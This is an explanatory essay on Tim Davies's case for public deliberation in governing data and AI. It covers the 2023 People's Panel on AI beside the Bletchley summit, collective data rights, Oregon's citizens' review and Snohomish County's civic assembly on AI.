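# Tim Davies on Public Deliberation and Participatory AI Governance

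## Tim Davies and the case for governing data and AI collectively

Tim Davies is a researcher on technology and public participation, and Director of Research and Practice at Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have a say in how organisations use data and artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the people who live with the results of decisions about these technologies should have a part in making them, and that they need time and evidence to decide well. He spent most of his earlier career on open data, which anyone may use and republish. According to Connected by Data's profile, *Tim Davies (he/him)*, he led a research network on open data in developing countries for the World Wide Web Foundation from 2013 to 2015. He then co-founded Open Data Services Co-operative, a worker-owned firm that does technical work on standards for publishing data, such as the one for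 public contracts, and was a director there until 2018. He also co-edited *The State of Open Data* (2019) and was founding director of the Global Data Barometer, which compares how countries handle data.

Jeni Tennison, a former chief executive of the Open Data Institute, launched Connected by Data in March 2022. In her launch essay, *Connected by data*, she listed what she thought collective approaches lacked: a story as attractive as "you own your data", practical methods, and legal duties, since an organisation can hold a citizens' jury and then ignore it. Davies joined that May, and public participation has been his main subject since. In *Weeknotes*, the public work diary he kept there, Davies (2022) remarked that the first Global Data Barometer report, which he was helping to finish, treated data governance as a key pillar but had relatively little on public participation in it.

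### What public deliberation is

In public deliberation, members of the public learn about an issue, hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a judgement. A survey skips these steps, so a survey about AI in hiring, for example, also counts the answers of people who had never considered the subject. A consultation gives people time to think, but it collects views only from those who choose to respond, which tends to favour companies and campaigners with staff to write submissions. Deliberation costs far more per person and reaches far fewer people, but it gives organisers a considered judgement from people who have had to listen to someone they disagree with.

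The best-known form is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose its members by lottery, known as sortition, and usually stratify the draw by age, region, education and other traits so that the group resembles the population or is deliberately diverse. Members hear experts, deliberate with facilitators and make recommendations. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, DemocracyNext counts over 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide and cites research suggesting that they can reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned proposals. DemocracyNext promotes such processes, so its count is safer to rely on than its account of their benefits.

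Choosing participants by lottery has a drawback when the subject is data. The Data Justice Lab (2022), a research group at Cardiff University, pointed out that data systems affect people unevenly, and that organisers have to balance a random cross-section of society against the need to hear marginalised groups. A panel of twelve may well include nobody the system has hurt. In *Nine considerations for effective global deliberation on AI*, Davies (2023) told organisers to start from the decision they want to influence and work backwards to the method. Advice to a government may need sortition, while a large, open online exercise may suit a company that wants views to use in developing an AI model. When money is short, he would start with the communities a technology affects. That is a sensible priority, though organisers can no longer claim that a panel recruited this way represents the whole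 nation.

### Why one person's consent controls so little

Data protection law works mainly by giving rights to the person the data describes. A company must tell her what it is doing with her data and sometimes ask permission, and she can demand to see or correct its records. The difficulty is that organisations often have little interest in her and use her data to make predictions about other people.

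An invented example shows how this happens. A car insurer has 10,000 customers, each paying £440 a year, and asks to record their driving through a phone app. Of these, 9,000 agree and 1,000 refuse. The insurer trains a model on the 9,000 and finds that night-shift workers cost an average of £600 a year to insure, against £400 for everyone else. Every customer gave an occupation and working hours on the application form, so the insurer can use this finding to set prices for all 10,000.

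| Customers | Number | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented, night workers | 1,800 | £440 | £600 |
| Consented, others | 7,200 | £440 | £400 |
| Refused, night workers | 200 | £440 | £600 |
| Refused, others | 800 | £440 | £400 |

The 200 night workers who refused pay £160 more, although the insurer never recorded any of their driving. Persuading a friend to withdraw would not help them either. If the model is a plain average and one of the 1,800 consenting night workers withdraws, even a driver so careful that her expected cost was zero, the average for the remaining 1,799 rises only from £600 to about £600.33. To lower their price, the 200 would need a great many strangers to refuse as well, and most of the other customers are saving £40.

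The underlying analysis comes from Salomé Viljoen, who argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that the most powerful technology companies collect data chiefly for insights about populations, which they can apply to anyone who shares the relevant feature. She distinguishes a vertical relation, between a person and the company collecting her data, from a horizontal one, between that person and everyone else on whom the data is used. In her example, the authorities photograph a tattooed prisoner, Adam, a firm builds a gang-recognition tool from such pictures, and police detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A right of refusal for Adam would probably protect Ben, because Adam would use it. Viljoen then supposes that Adam has left his gang, regrets his involvement, and willingly posts his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts in the hope of helping to identify other members. Strengthening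 Adam's right to consent would not protect Ben in this case, because Adam wants to share the data.

Individual rights are still useful. The night worker who refused the app still has data protection rights over her own application form, because the insurer uses it to set her price. Viljoen herself would keep individual rights against re-identification from aggregate data and over unique biometric identifiers.

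The argument also doesn't show that public deliberation is necessary. A parliament could ban pricing by shift pattern without convening a citizens' panel. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to govern data, but her candidates include workers' data collectives and expanded statistical agencies, neither of which needs such a panel. She also objects that private data trusts, where people pool their rights under a trustee, often recognise only the people who supplied the data. In the insurer's case, a trust like that would represent the 9,000 but not the 1,000.

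### From criticising MyData to writing with it

The MyData movement campaigns for individuals to control their personal data. When its conference met in Helsinki in June 2022, Davies complained in *Weeknotes* that it was "doubling-down" on individual data sovereignty in ways that did little to challenge a narrow conversation about data. At a panel he had recently attended at another conference, people had struggled to imagine collective control over data, or in many cases any control beyond resisting its collection.

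Eighteen months later, in December 2023, Davies co-wrote MyData Global's paper *In this together* with the movement's own organisation. Its seven authors came from the advocacy organisations MyData Global, Connected by Data, the Aapti Institute and the Datasphere Initiative. A meeting in Costa Rica that June had laid the groundwork. Davies recorded in a later *Weeknotes* entry that Connected by Data and its partners gathered 15 researchers, advocates and organisers there to work on global policy for collective data governance, meaning decisions about data made through or with the groups affected.

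The paper's most useful distinction is between data "from me", data "about me" and data "that impacts me". Data "from me" is what a person provides or generates, such as an address on a form. Data "about me" includes what others collect or infer, such as a doctor's notes or an advertiser's profile. Data "that impacts me" may not identify anyone. The paper's example is wastewater monitoring that a government uses to decide on a lockdown. Arguments over whether data is "personal" tend to overlook this third kind.

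The first of three findings is that individual data protection rights are necessary but insufficient. People need the right to see what data a company holds on them, but using that right takes awareness and a good deal of patience, and it gives them little influence over data that affects them but isn't about them.

Another is that individual rights can strengthen group approaches. A delivery rider who requests her records learns how an app treated her. If three hundred riders request and compare their records, they may find a pattern that a union can bargain over. However, the authors read the EU's Data Governance Act as preventing people from delegating their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European data protection law, to a body such as a data cooperative. Each rider would have to make her own request.

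The paper also finds gaps that neither approach can fill alone. It sorts the available tools by who can use them and whether they work before or after harm occurs. It finds few tools of any kind, and a conspicuous gap where data affects people but neither comes from them nor describes them. The paper concludes that filling this gap requires interlocking individual and collective mechanisms. This is its least developed part, because it does not design such a mechanism and its recommendations are mostly about how campaigners should talk and coordinate.

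Four organisations set out to find common ground, so their conclusion that their approaches are complementary is unsurprising. It was still a change of emphasis for Davies. In 2022 he treated the focus on individual control as an obstacle to better thinking. By the end of 2023 he was describing individual rights as something to build on, though he still argued that they are not enough on their own.

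### Does existing law already protect groups?

One objection to collective data rights is that groups may not need them, because discrimination law and consumer law apply whatever data a company used. Tennison (2024) took up this objection in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, with support from Davies. Connected by Data had commissioned AWO, a law firm and consultancy, to analyse British law in three hypothetical cases where an algorithm harms people without using personal data about them. Although Tennison runs a campaign for collective data rights, much of her evidence supports the objection.

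In her railway case, a train company lets an algorithm raise fares at busy times. Existing law protects passengers fairly well here. Consumer law requires clear prices, and competition law forbids a dominant company from charging excessive ones. One passenger can bring a claim on behalf of all those who don't opt out, and the possible damages are large enough that outside investors will often fund the case. Equality law is less help, since the company could probably defend any indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to smooth demand. The bigger problem is noticing an unfair fare, because no passenger knows what the fare ought to have been.

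The outcome is much worse in the police case. London's Metropolitan Police uses anonymised crime statistics to allocate patrols, and stop-and-search increases in districts where many ethnic minority residents live. Public bodies have a legal duty to have due regard to equality, but the force could meet it by weighing the effect, and then lawfully carry on. Residents could ask a court to review the decision, but they would have to do so within three months, would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would get no damages if they won. They might never learn that the system existed, because the police can refuse freedom of information requests about patrols.

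Tennison's last case concerns a social media company whose automated moderation removes legitimate posts, many of them by or for LGBTQ+ users. The Online Safety Act makes large platforms publish impact assessments and lets certain organisations complain to the regulator on behalf of those affected, though AWO judged its protections for free expression relatively weak.

The cases suggest that groups fare best where a regulator has strong powers and there is money to recover, and worst where a public body has wide discretion. Tennison concludes that collective data rights, meaning legal rights that a group or its representative could exercise, would make collective action easier but are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. She rates three of them as highly feasible: consultation of affected communities during impact assessments, redress for group harms, and access to information about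 systems. She rates the feasibility of a community's right to control data as low. She also tests a form of community consent, or a right to say no, with the same kinds of exception as the GDPR, for public tasks, legal obligations and legitimate interests. She finds that all three of her cases would fall under at least one exception.

Group rights could also hurt individuals. Tennison cites the legal scholar Asaf Lubin, who fears "unjust collectives" that put the majority's interests first. If the insurer's 10,000 customers voted on the new prices, 8,000 would stand to gain £40 each and 2,000 to lose £160 each. If they voted for their own financial interests, the prices would pass with the group's consent, leaving the night workers who voted no even worse off. Tennison answers that data systems mostly serve majorities already, and that people call for collective rights precisely to give minorities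 a means of defence. But that purpose does not stop a majority from capturing the rights, and Tennison accepts that any law would need specific rules on who represents a community and how minorities take part, which she leaves as open questions. Deliberation might improve on a bare vote, since the winners would have to hear from the losers and give reasons, but they could still choose the prices that benefit them.

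### From data to AI

The problem with consent also applies to AI, which the insurer already uses, because developers build AI systems from data about many people and organisations then use them on others. Davies wrote in 2023, "Many AI governance questions are also data governance questions". He worried that excitement over the newest models would distract from duller systems that affect people's lives just as much.

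AI also adds problems of its own. In *Making the case for public participation in AI procurement*, Davies (2025) gives three reasons for involving the public when governments buy AI. Its benefits and risks are uncertain, so officials need to hear from people it would affect in different ways. It also becomes infrastructure, like a road, and is hard to change once other services depend on it. Finally, it can move discretion away from people who are accountable for their decisions. Davies gives the example of case management in social work. When the work runs on paper and conversation, a family or a social worker who spots a problem can persuade managers to change the practice. Once the council has built its routines into a supplier's software, it may be possible to change them only through management and the contract. Davies also cautions against treating AI as too exceptional, since proportionate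 public involvement would benefit other public purchasing too.

All this calls for oversight, but Tennison and Davies argue in *Let's give people power over AI* that it should not be left to experts, because the decisions depend on values as well as facts. They suggest that sending patrols to streets with a run of burglaries may be acceptable, while a similar system that increases stop-and-search in minority neighbourhoods is not. An engineer can estimate how often the predictions are wrong, but has no special standing to say how much policing residents should accept. Tennison and Davies think that judgement belongs to the people affected, not to the vendors. Experts still have an important role as witnesses, as they did for the People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 people whom Connected by Data brought together in 2023.

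The case for public deliberation is harder to make against elected officials, because voters chose them and can remove them, which is not true of a panel drawn by lottery. In 2023 Davies urged organisers to build on existing institutions, and he does not propose to bypass officials. He argues that officials deciding alone will miss things and make mistakes. Looking at bills that listed permitted uses of data in June 2022, he saw that a fixed list goes out of date, while a list that ministers can extend invites lobbying. He thought a participatory process might do better than either. In *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (2025), Davies and the political scientist Anna Colom argued that patients, students, underpaid data workers and people living near data centres know things about AI that technical discussions leave out.

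These are good reasons for officials to listen, but weaker reasons for a panel to prevail when it disagrees with an elected council. The "shared decision-making" that Davies and Colom call for does not settle who makes the final decision. Officials may also listen only for show. The Data Justice Lab warned that when the commissioning body keeps the agenda narrow, deliberation can lend legitimacy to its policy, which the researchers call "participation-washing". Davies saw the same risk with technology companies. He wrote in 2023 that if the public's views go only into the development of a firm's model, and the wider governance of the system is not open to discussion, the exercise may leave more power with the firm.

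## The 2023 People's Panel on AI and how citizens can review a summit

Davies tested his argument most directly in autumn 2023, when he led the People's Panel on AI while the British government was holding its AI Safety Summit. The project was a deliberative review, in which a panel of citizens follows a summit, report or proposal. The members make no decisions, but they listen to people with more influence than they have, question some of them, and publish an assessment of what those people got right and what they missed.

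### An unofficial panel beside an official summit

The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, one of the panel's funders, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and representatives of over 20 countries discussed AI behind closed doors. In its summary of the preparatory meetings, the government worried about "public scepticism and fears" slowing the adoption of AI. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, objected that those meetings had included few, if any, direct discussions with the public, and that officials seemed to think the answer was a publicity campaign.

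The panel was not part of the summit. Davies attached it to the AI Fringe, a week of talks involving companies, universities and campaigners, which its organisers described in their closing report as a separate event. Panel members spent days at the Fringe but did not go to Bletchley, where the summit was held. They watched recordings of a plenary session and considered the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement, so they had less to go on when assessing the summit than when assessing the Fringe.

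The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, was the panel's "anchor funder", according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). The Kavli Centre and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, both at Cambridge University, also contributed funding, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, funded an independent evaluation. The advisory group included a director of Milltown Partners, the consultancy that ran the Fringe, which the panel was reviewing.

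### From 490 volunteers to 11 people in London

Connected by Data had six weeks to turn a design into a working panel. It used the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies. The foundation sent details to people who had already signed up to hear about such projects. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, reported that over 490 people expressed an interest and the foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12. Half were women, their ages ran from 22 to 70, and they came from across England but not the rest of the UK. The draw also took account of how much people already knew about AI and, as Tennison and Davies add, how deprived their area was.

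Everyone on the People's Panel had joined a list of willing participants and could spare four days in London at short notice. Stratifying can balance a panel by age or region, but it does little to correct for this kind of self-selection. For a later panel on digital identity, the UK government planned to post invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households and recruit up to 120 people. People who reply to such a letter are also volunteers, but the organisers don't start from a list of people who have already said they are willing to take part.

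The panel's small size is a separate problem. If one person in 20 has had a benefit wrongly stopped by an automated system, a random group of 11 has a 57% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.2% for a group of 120. Connected by Data, which edited the panel's chapter in the Fringe report, concedes there that "no one group can speak for the entire public". That is a fair answer, but the chapter's description of the 11 as a "representative group" is hard to defend.

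The 12 members met on Zoom on 25 October, and 11 took part in the London sessions, which began on Tuesday 31 October. Hopkins Van Mil, a public dialogue firm, facilitated the panel. On the first day the members heard Nick Clegg of Meta and discussed the afternoon with Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at Mozilla. On Wednesday they tried ChatGPT and had short, timed conversations with scientists about AI in health, work and creative life. On Thursday they watched the summit recordings and questioned four invited experts, including an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They spent Friday morning, 3 November, writing recommendations, and presented them that afternoon to an audience from industry, government, universities and campaign groups.

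### What the panel recommended

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the seven recommendations the same day. In summary, the panel wanted:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and impartial experts as well as governments, and involves the global south.
2. A British system of AI governance centred on citizens, with round tables of scientists, ethicists, companies and others supplying the evidence.
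3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home and at work, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with retraining, perhaps from a dedicated tax fund that employers would pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept on as part of it.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
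7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

Some of the recommendations are more specific than others. A minister could estimate the cost of the retraining fund, or reject it. The sixth recommendation is so broad that hardly anyone could object to it, which also makes it hard to act on.

The flight recorder is the most original item. Suppose a hospital's AI system sends a seriously ill patient home. A recorder might hold what staff typed in, which version of the model was running and what it advised, so that an inquiry could work out whether the model or the staff had made the mistake. The company could keep this private until something went wrong. The panel wanted the record "shared openly" at that point, whereas the Fringe report describes narrower access, with a tamper-proof record available to investigators and inquiries when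 that is in the public interest. Neither version settles who could order a company to release the record.

The members also reviewed the week. They were glad to have heard about jobs, education, elections, the creative industries and the need for regulation. They liked the comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power, and were pleased that not everyone thought AI was a good idea. They wanted more on climate change, on the power that technologists hold, on the harm AI was already doing through social media, and on how citizens should be involved. They also asked for practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The panel therefore wanted more on both present harms and catastrophe, whereas many critics of the summit complained that it dwelt on catastrophe at the expense of present harms.

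Members also drew some red lines in their discussions. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023), these included AI that increases inequality or division, the abuse of personal data, and the replacement of judges and jurors.

In their first, second and fifth recommendations, the panel's members asked for more public involvement, which Connected by Data campaigns for. The organisers had asked them to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and had taken them to a Fringe session on public voice where one of the speakers praised the panel. Those recommendations are therefore weak evidence of a wider public demand. However, outside firms ran the lottery and the discussions, and people who have just spent a week being listened to may well want more of it without prompting.

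### How quickly the members learned

In a March 2024 write-up, Connected by Data said the panel had proved that the public can understand AI quickly, at little cost and "with meaningful outcomes", though the evidence for speed is better than the evidence for outcomes.

The organisers thought members were offering informed views after about six hours of discussion. In one example from their notes, members asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, and it named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before. Many were surprised that the model had no live knowledge of the world, which led them to ask what data had gone into it. In another example, a member worked out that a medical system learns from existing records, so it can't do better than a doctor where there are none. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had feared that six weeks' preparation was too little for proper deliberation.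 She concluded afterwards that she had not dropped any of its principles, and began trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other projects. She was not a neutral judge of her own work, but her early doubts make her conclusion more convincing.

These are remarks the organisers selected, though, not measurements of what anyone knew. The lottery also deliberately included people who felt confident explaining AI, so not everyone was new to the subject. Members may have grown more hopeful as they learned what AI could not do, as Tennison and Davies emphasise, but that doesn't show they understood it better. Such limits can also disappear, and chatbots now routinely search the web. The week showed that 11 willing people can discuss AI sensibly and agree on proposals within four days. They did not have to judge a technical dispute, such as whether a company's safety tests are good enough, which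 would be harder.

### Whether their questions added anything

At Wednesday's session on public voice, members asked the question the organisers quote most often, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*). They thought the discussion should start with what is good for society, not with the technology. That evening they drew up their own questions, including how people want to work and travel, and whether we need schools. Helena Hollis, a researcher at Connected by Data, later explained the appeal of this approach in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. She said that anyone can say what sort of life they want, whereas only certain people can answer questions about what AI can do.

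Some of the experts were impressed. One person at the verdict session said they had realised "how in the weeds we get" from listening to the members, who asked about their jobs and a disabled neighbour. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the technology trade body TechUK, was warm but more measured, saying that some of the recommendations were already part of the debate and that the crucial point was the need to involve people at all.

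Walker was right that much of it was familiar. That August, Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, had proposed that we judge an AI technology by asking who will benefit, who will be worse off and whether it is reversible. The academics' chapter in the Fringe report describes his proposal, so the panel's chapter goes too far when it claims, a few pages later, that the panel's members contributed insights "that would otherwise be absent". The members probably added a different kind of authority. Tennison and Davies mention retired engineers, carers and tearoom owners among them, and a company may find it easier to dismiss a sociologist's question than the same question from people like these.

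### Whether the panel changed policy

There is no good evidence that the panel influenced policy. Two weeks after the verdict, Davies reported one early "ripple", a reference to the panel in an environmental charity's account of an event on AI and climate change. In December two members, Janet and Sharif, spoke in the opening session of TechUK's Digital Ethics Summit. The foreword to the Fringe report, published as the government was responding to a consultation on its AI white paper, welcomed the attention that ministers had given to bias, data protection and skills. But companies, academics and campaigners had also raised these subjects at the Fringe, so the ministers' attention doesn't show that the panel influenced them.

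In March 2024 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a conference that she was not aware of any consultation process that would give citizens meaningful engagement on science and technology, according to Computer Weekly. A DSIT official had met the panel only four months earlier. Connected by Data said that "making sure" policymakers took the recommendations seriously was still a challenge for the future. It accepted that a review like this may include the public as "voices and perspectives" but not as decision makers. The panel lacked docking, meaning a connection to an institution with power to act, and nobody in government had promised to reply to it.

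### Oregon's version has readers and a place in law

The US state of Oregon has a much better established form of deliberative review. Voters there can vote directly on laws that citizens propose by petition, and since 2011 a state commission has been responsible for convening panels to examine some of these proposals. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, each panel has 18 to 24 members, who meet for three to five days and normally give supporters and opponents equal time. The state then prints the panel's findings in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

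The Oregon panel doesn't need to reach consensus. Under state law (*ORS 250.141*), it can file one statement in favour of the measure and another against, each of up to 250 words, along with key findings and a tally of how many members agreed with them. In a trial on a 2008 proposal to limit bilingual teaching, nine members were for it and 14 against, and each side wrote a page giving its reasons. The People's Panel could easily have published a similar tally but didn't, although its members disagreed on some points. A reader can't tell whether all 11 wanted employers to pay for retraining or only six.

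Oregon also has stronger evidence of an effect. A briefing on the process for the Oregon Legislature reports that people who read a panel's statement knew more about the measure than a control group who had not. Its compiler was studying with Healthy Democracy, the non-profit that designed the review, but the research was independent. Oregon's panels have an easier task in one respect, because a ballot measure has a fixed text and voters must say yes or no to it. A summit produces speeches and a declaration, and it is much less clear who should act on a panel's opinion of them, or how. At the time of the briefing, the state had never funded the reviews despite their legal status, and they relied on private donations.

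### After the panel

In early 2024 Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* called on the organisers of future summits to hold a deliberative review alongside them, and on sponsors to budget for it. According to the March write-up, such a review costs money, but only a small share of the event's total. No figure is given, but the claim is plausible because a few days of hotels, travel and facilitation cost little compared with an international summit. The review is still only worth paying for if someone uses the results.

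Most members agreed to stay involved, and they met monthly on Zoom. The organisers had not planned for these meetings and at first promised to support them only until the end of March 2024.

A more formal role came with Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and commissioned Connected by Data to convene an advisory panel. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes six members, chosen for their varied backgrounds from people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. Three of them, Margaret, Sharif and Adam, appear to have come from the 2023 panel. The members met online six times between July 2024 and February 2025 to comment on the programme's research, and at one meeting they gave DSIT officials their views on early designs for a new digital centre of government. The panel offered advice from experienced participants rather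 than a deliberative review by people new to the subject, but its influence is easier to trace. The researchers had asked for the advice and could act on it, and the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits the panel with one small change, the decision to publish findings as a webtoon, a comic for reading on screen.

None of the later summits in the series, in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, appears to have had a comparable review. Paris came closest. According to the *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024), 11,661 people took part in an online consultation before the summit, and the organisers sent the results to its working groups. Participants could propose ideas and vote on them, but they did not deliberate. During the summit, about 70 students met for two days at the École normale supérieure,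 a Paris university, to question experts and draft a plan for governing AI, according to the Fondation de l'ENS's *AI in the city*. The students did deliberate, but they were not a cross-section of the public, and their task was to write their own plan rather than assess the summit.

The Indian government also invited public comments before its summit, according to the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Public consultation for the Indian AI Impact Summit 2026*. Davies and other researchers on public participation met on the sidelines. In the Deccan Herald that February, he and Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute complained that participation too often meant short consultations or pilot projects with little influence, and they called participation without power "performance."

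## How public deliberation could influence regulators and AI companies

A citizens' panel has no power of its own, so its influence depends on "docking", its connection to an institution that can act. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Davies and his co-authors count both formal and informal connections as docking. The connection would be formal if a law required a council to respond to a panel's report, and informal if an official read the report because she trusted the person who sent it.

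The report separates insider tactics from outsider tactics. Insiders work through the institution by getting a mandate before the panel meets, lobbying the people who will decide, or writing a report for a policy process already under way. Outsiders put pressure on the institution through social movements, public campaigns and assemblies that people set up for themselves.

A mandate is probably the strongest insider tactic because the institution has agreed in advance to listen, but organisers usually have to accept its question in return. Campaigners who create their own assembly can choose the question, but then have to get powerful people to care about the answer. The People's Panel had neither a mandate nor a mass movement behind it.

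### The commissioner chooses the question

Suppose three organisations each want a panel on software that screens job applicants. A government department asks what employers should have to tell applicants. The company selling the software asks how it should word a rejection. A charitable foundation asks whether software should reject anyone at all. Only the foundation's panel can easily say that software shouldn't reject applicants, but nobody is required to read its answer.

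Governments tend to want proposals they have the power to carry out and can defend in public. Companies want to know what customers will accept, preferably before they build it. Independent funders can support deliberation on broader questions. In October 2023, for example, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and the Center for New Democratic Processes convened 40 randomly selected US residents online for eight days to discuss high-risk AI. Brookings, a think tank that held an event about the assembly, presented it as a step towards understanding public sentiment and shaping the wider conversation, aims that fall well short of changing a rule.

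Organisers have tried to work out what would persuade more institutions to take part. In *Connected Conversation*, his record of a 2024 meeting, Davies described an "AI Deliberation Incentive Map" that colleagues were drawing up. It was a large matrix of the questions different institutions might have about deliberation, and his colleagues still hoped to test it with those institutions.

### How a flight recorder could become a rule

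Several organisations would have to act to put the panel's recommendation for a "black box flight recorder" into practice. Until they did, British investigators could not count on finding a record of what the AI system did in the earlier example, where a hospital's system sends a seriously ill patient home.

| Step | Who would have to act | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Take up the idea | Ministers and officials at DSIT | Nobody in government promised the panel a reply |
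| Decide what to record | A standards body, with developers, hospitals and patients | Companies may want to protect trade secrets, and the records would contain medical details |
| Make recording compulsory | Parliament, or the medical devices regulator if its existing powers stretch that far | Ministers may not find time for a bill, and the regulator may doubt its powers |
| Check that companies comply | The regulator | It may lack the staff or technical skill |
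| Open the record after harm | A patient-safety investigator, coroner or court | The hospital may not realise that the AI was involved |

The idea is feasible. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, and authorities can demand the logs. The European Commission proposed these rules in 2021, so they did not come from the panel.

A committee of engineers and lawyers would probably change the panel's version most at the second step, where it might well replace open access with access for investigators only. That choice depends on how to weigh the public's right to know against a patient's privacy, so it would be a good question to take back to a panel. A panel would be less suited to reading the record. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly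 suited to diagnosing technical incidents, because they usually lack the specialist knowledge and because sharing the details could be dangerous.

A hospital could also require a recorder in its next contract with a supplier, without waiting for Parliament. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) mentions government buying power as one way to get binding commitments from developers. The contract would cover only one hospital, but a supplier that has built a recorder for one customer has less reason to tell the next that it can't be done. If the proposal stalled in Parliament, outsiders might revive it, for example through a campaign by bereaved families, which a minister would find harder to ignore than a panel's report from 2023.

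### A legal right to take part

Panels would depend less on sympathetic officials if the law required organisations to involve the public. Connected by Data made the case for such a law to a parliamentary inquiry in November 2022. It asked for regulation that recognised AI's collective impacts, a right for affected people and communities to participate in developing and governing AI, and powers for organisations to enforce the rules on their behalf.

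The evidence distinguishes data subjects, who have rights under data protection law, from decision subjects, who are affected by the decision and may have no such rights. Connected by Data used the example of racial bias in insurance prices to explain why individual complaints were not enough. A customer cannot detect bias from her own quote alone. Someone has to compare many customers' quotes, so companies would have to publish data on the overall effects of their systems, and campaign groups would need the right to complain about what they found. Article 80(2) of the EU's GDPR lets countries allow such groups to complain without an individual's instruction, but the UK chose not to.

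Connected by Data wanted general rules for AI in recruitment, made in consultation with the public, and further rules inside each organisation, made with employees and prospective applicants. Existing regulators would do most of the oversight, and a body reporting to Parliament, possibly the National Audit Office, would monitor the public sector. The evidence sets out no standard for how much weight an employer would have to give to applicants' views. Without one, an employer could hold a meeting, take notes and carry on as before, much as the Metropolitan Police could meet its equality duty in Tennison's hypothetical case. The power to complain would probably have changed more, because it would give a group with time and expertise a reason to look for the problem.

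Participants at the 2024 meeting noted that the next government would have to return to data protection reform, and saw a chance to make public voice a legal requirement. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without creating any general right to participate. The Act made it easier for organisations to take significant decisions by software alone, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards that remain are also individual rights. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to step in.

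British law provides two limited openings for public input. An organisation planning a risky use of personal data must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves much to the organisation's judgement. The 2025 Act also requires the data protection regulator to set up a panel when it prepares a statutory code of practice, and to include people likely to be affected, or their representatives, alongside experts. This formally links public input to the regulator's work, although the regulator picks the members rather than choosing them by lottery. Campaign groups still can't bring a data protection complaint without an affected person's authority.

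### What officials are afraid of

Some public bodies involve the public even when no law requires it. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), by Judith Townend, examines what encourages them to do so, focusing on justice and education. Townend drew on interviews with eight civil servants and participation specialists. She used a "story completion" method, in which they could first answer about a hypothetical case, because she expected people to be franker about an imaginary department than about their own.

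Most of the interviewees described a risk-averse culture in which civil servants feared the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. Money and time were also obstacles, and the interviewees saw budgets partly as a sign of how much senior people cared. They thought explaining the benefits and finding senior champions would help. They also saw the government's push for AI as an opportunity, because well-designed engagement on AI might make the civil service more willing to engage the public on other subjects.

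The sample of eight people is small, and all of them had worked on participation in central government, so the study leaves out officials who never considered it. Still, the finding about fear is useful for planning docking. Nervous officials want to avoid proposals that a minister could be shown to have rejected, so asking for a public reply may make a department less likely to agree to a panel. Townend recommends starting small, training policy officials, rewarding engagement in their careers and paying for independent evaluations.

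### Snohomish County asks its residents

Snohomish County, home to over 870,000 people in the Seattle area, gave its residents a more official role. In July 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to hold a citizens' assembly, which it called a civic assembly, on how county government should use AI. The council kept the final decision, but according to *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in the local paper, The Herald, the plan was for it to say which proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why.

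Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, recruited members by post and paid each of them $500. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work on the first weekend of May 2026, while *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by the public radio station KNKX, gives the number as 29. Most likely, some people dropped out over the three weekends, in which case the final group may have matched the county less closely than the original one.

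Members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. They called for humans to make all final decisions, for staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and for a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace an entire department or type of job fell short with 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than it needed. The final report also listed proposals that more than half of the members backed, so the council can still see this one.

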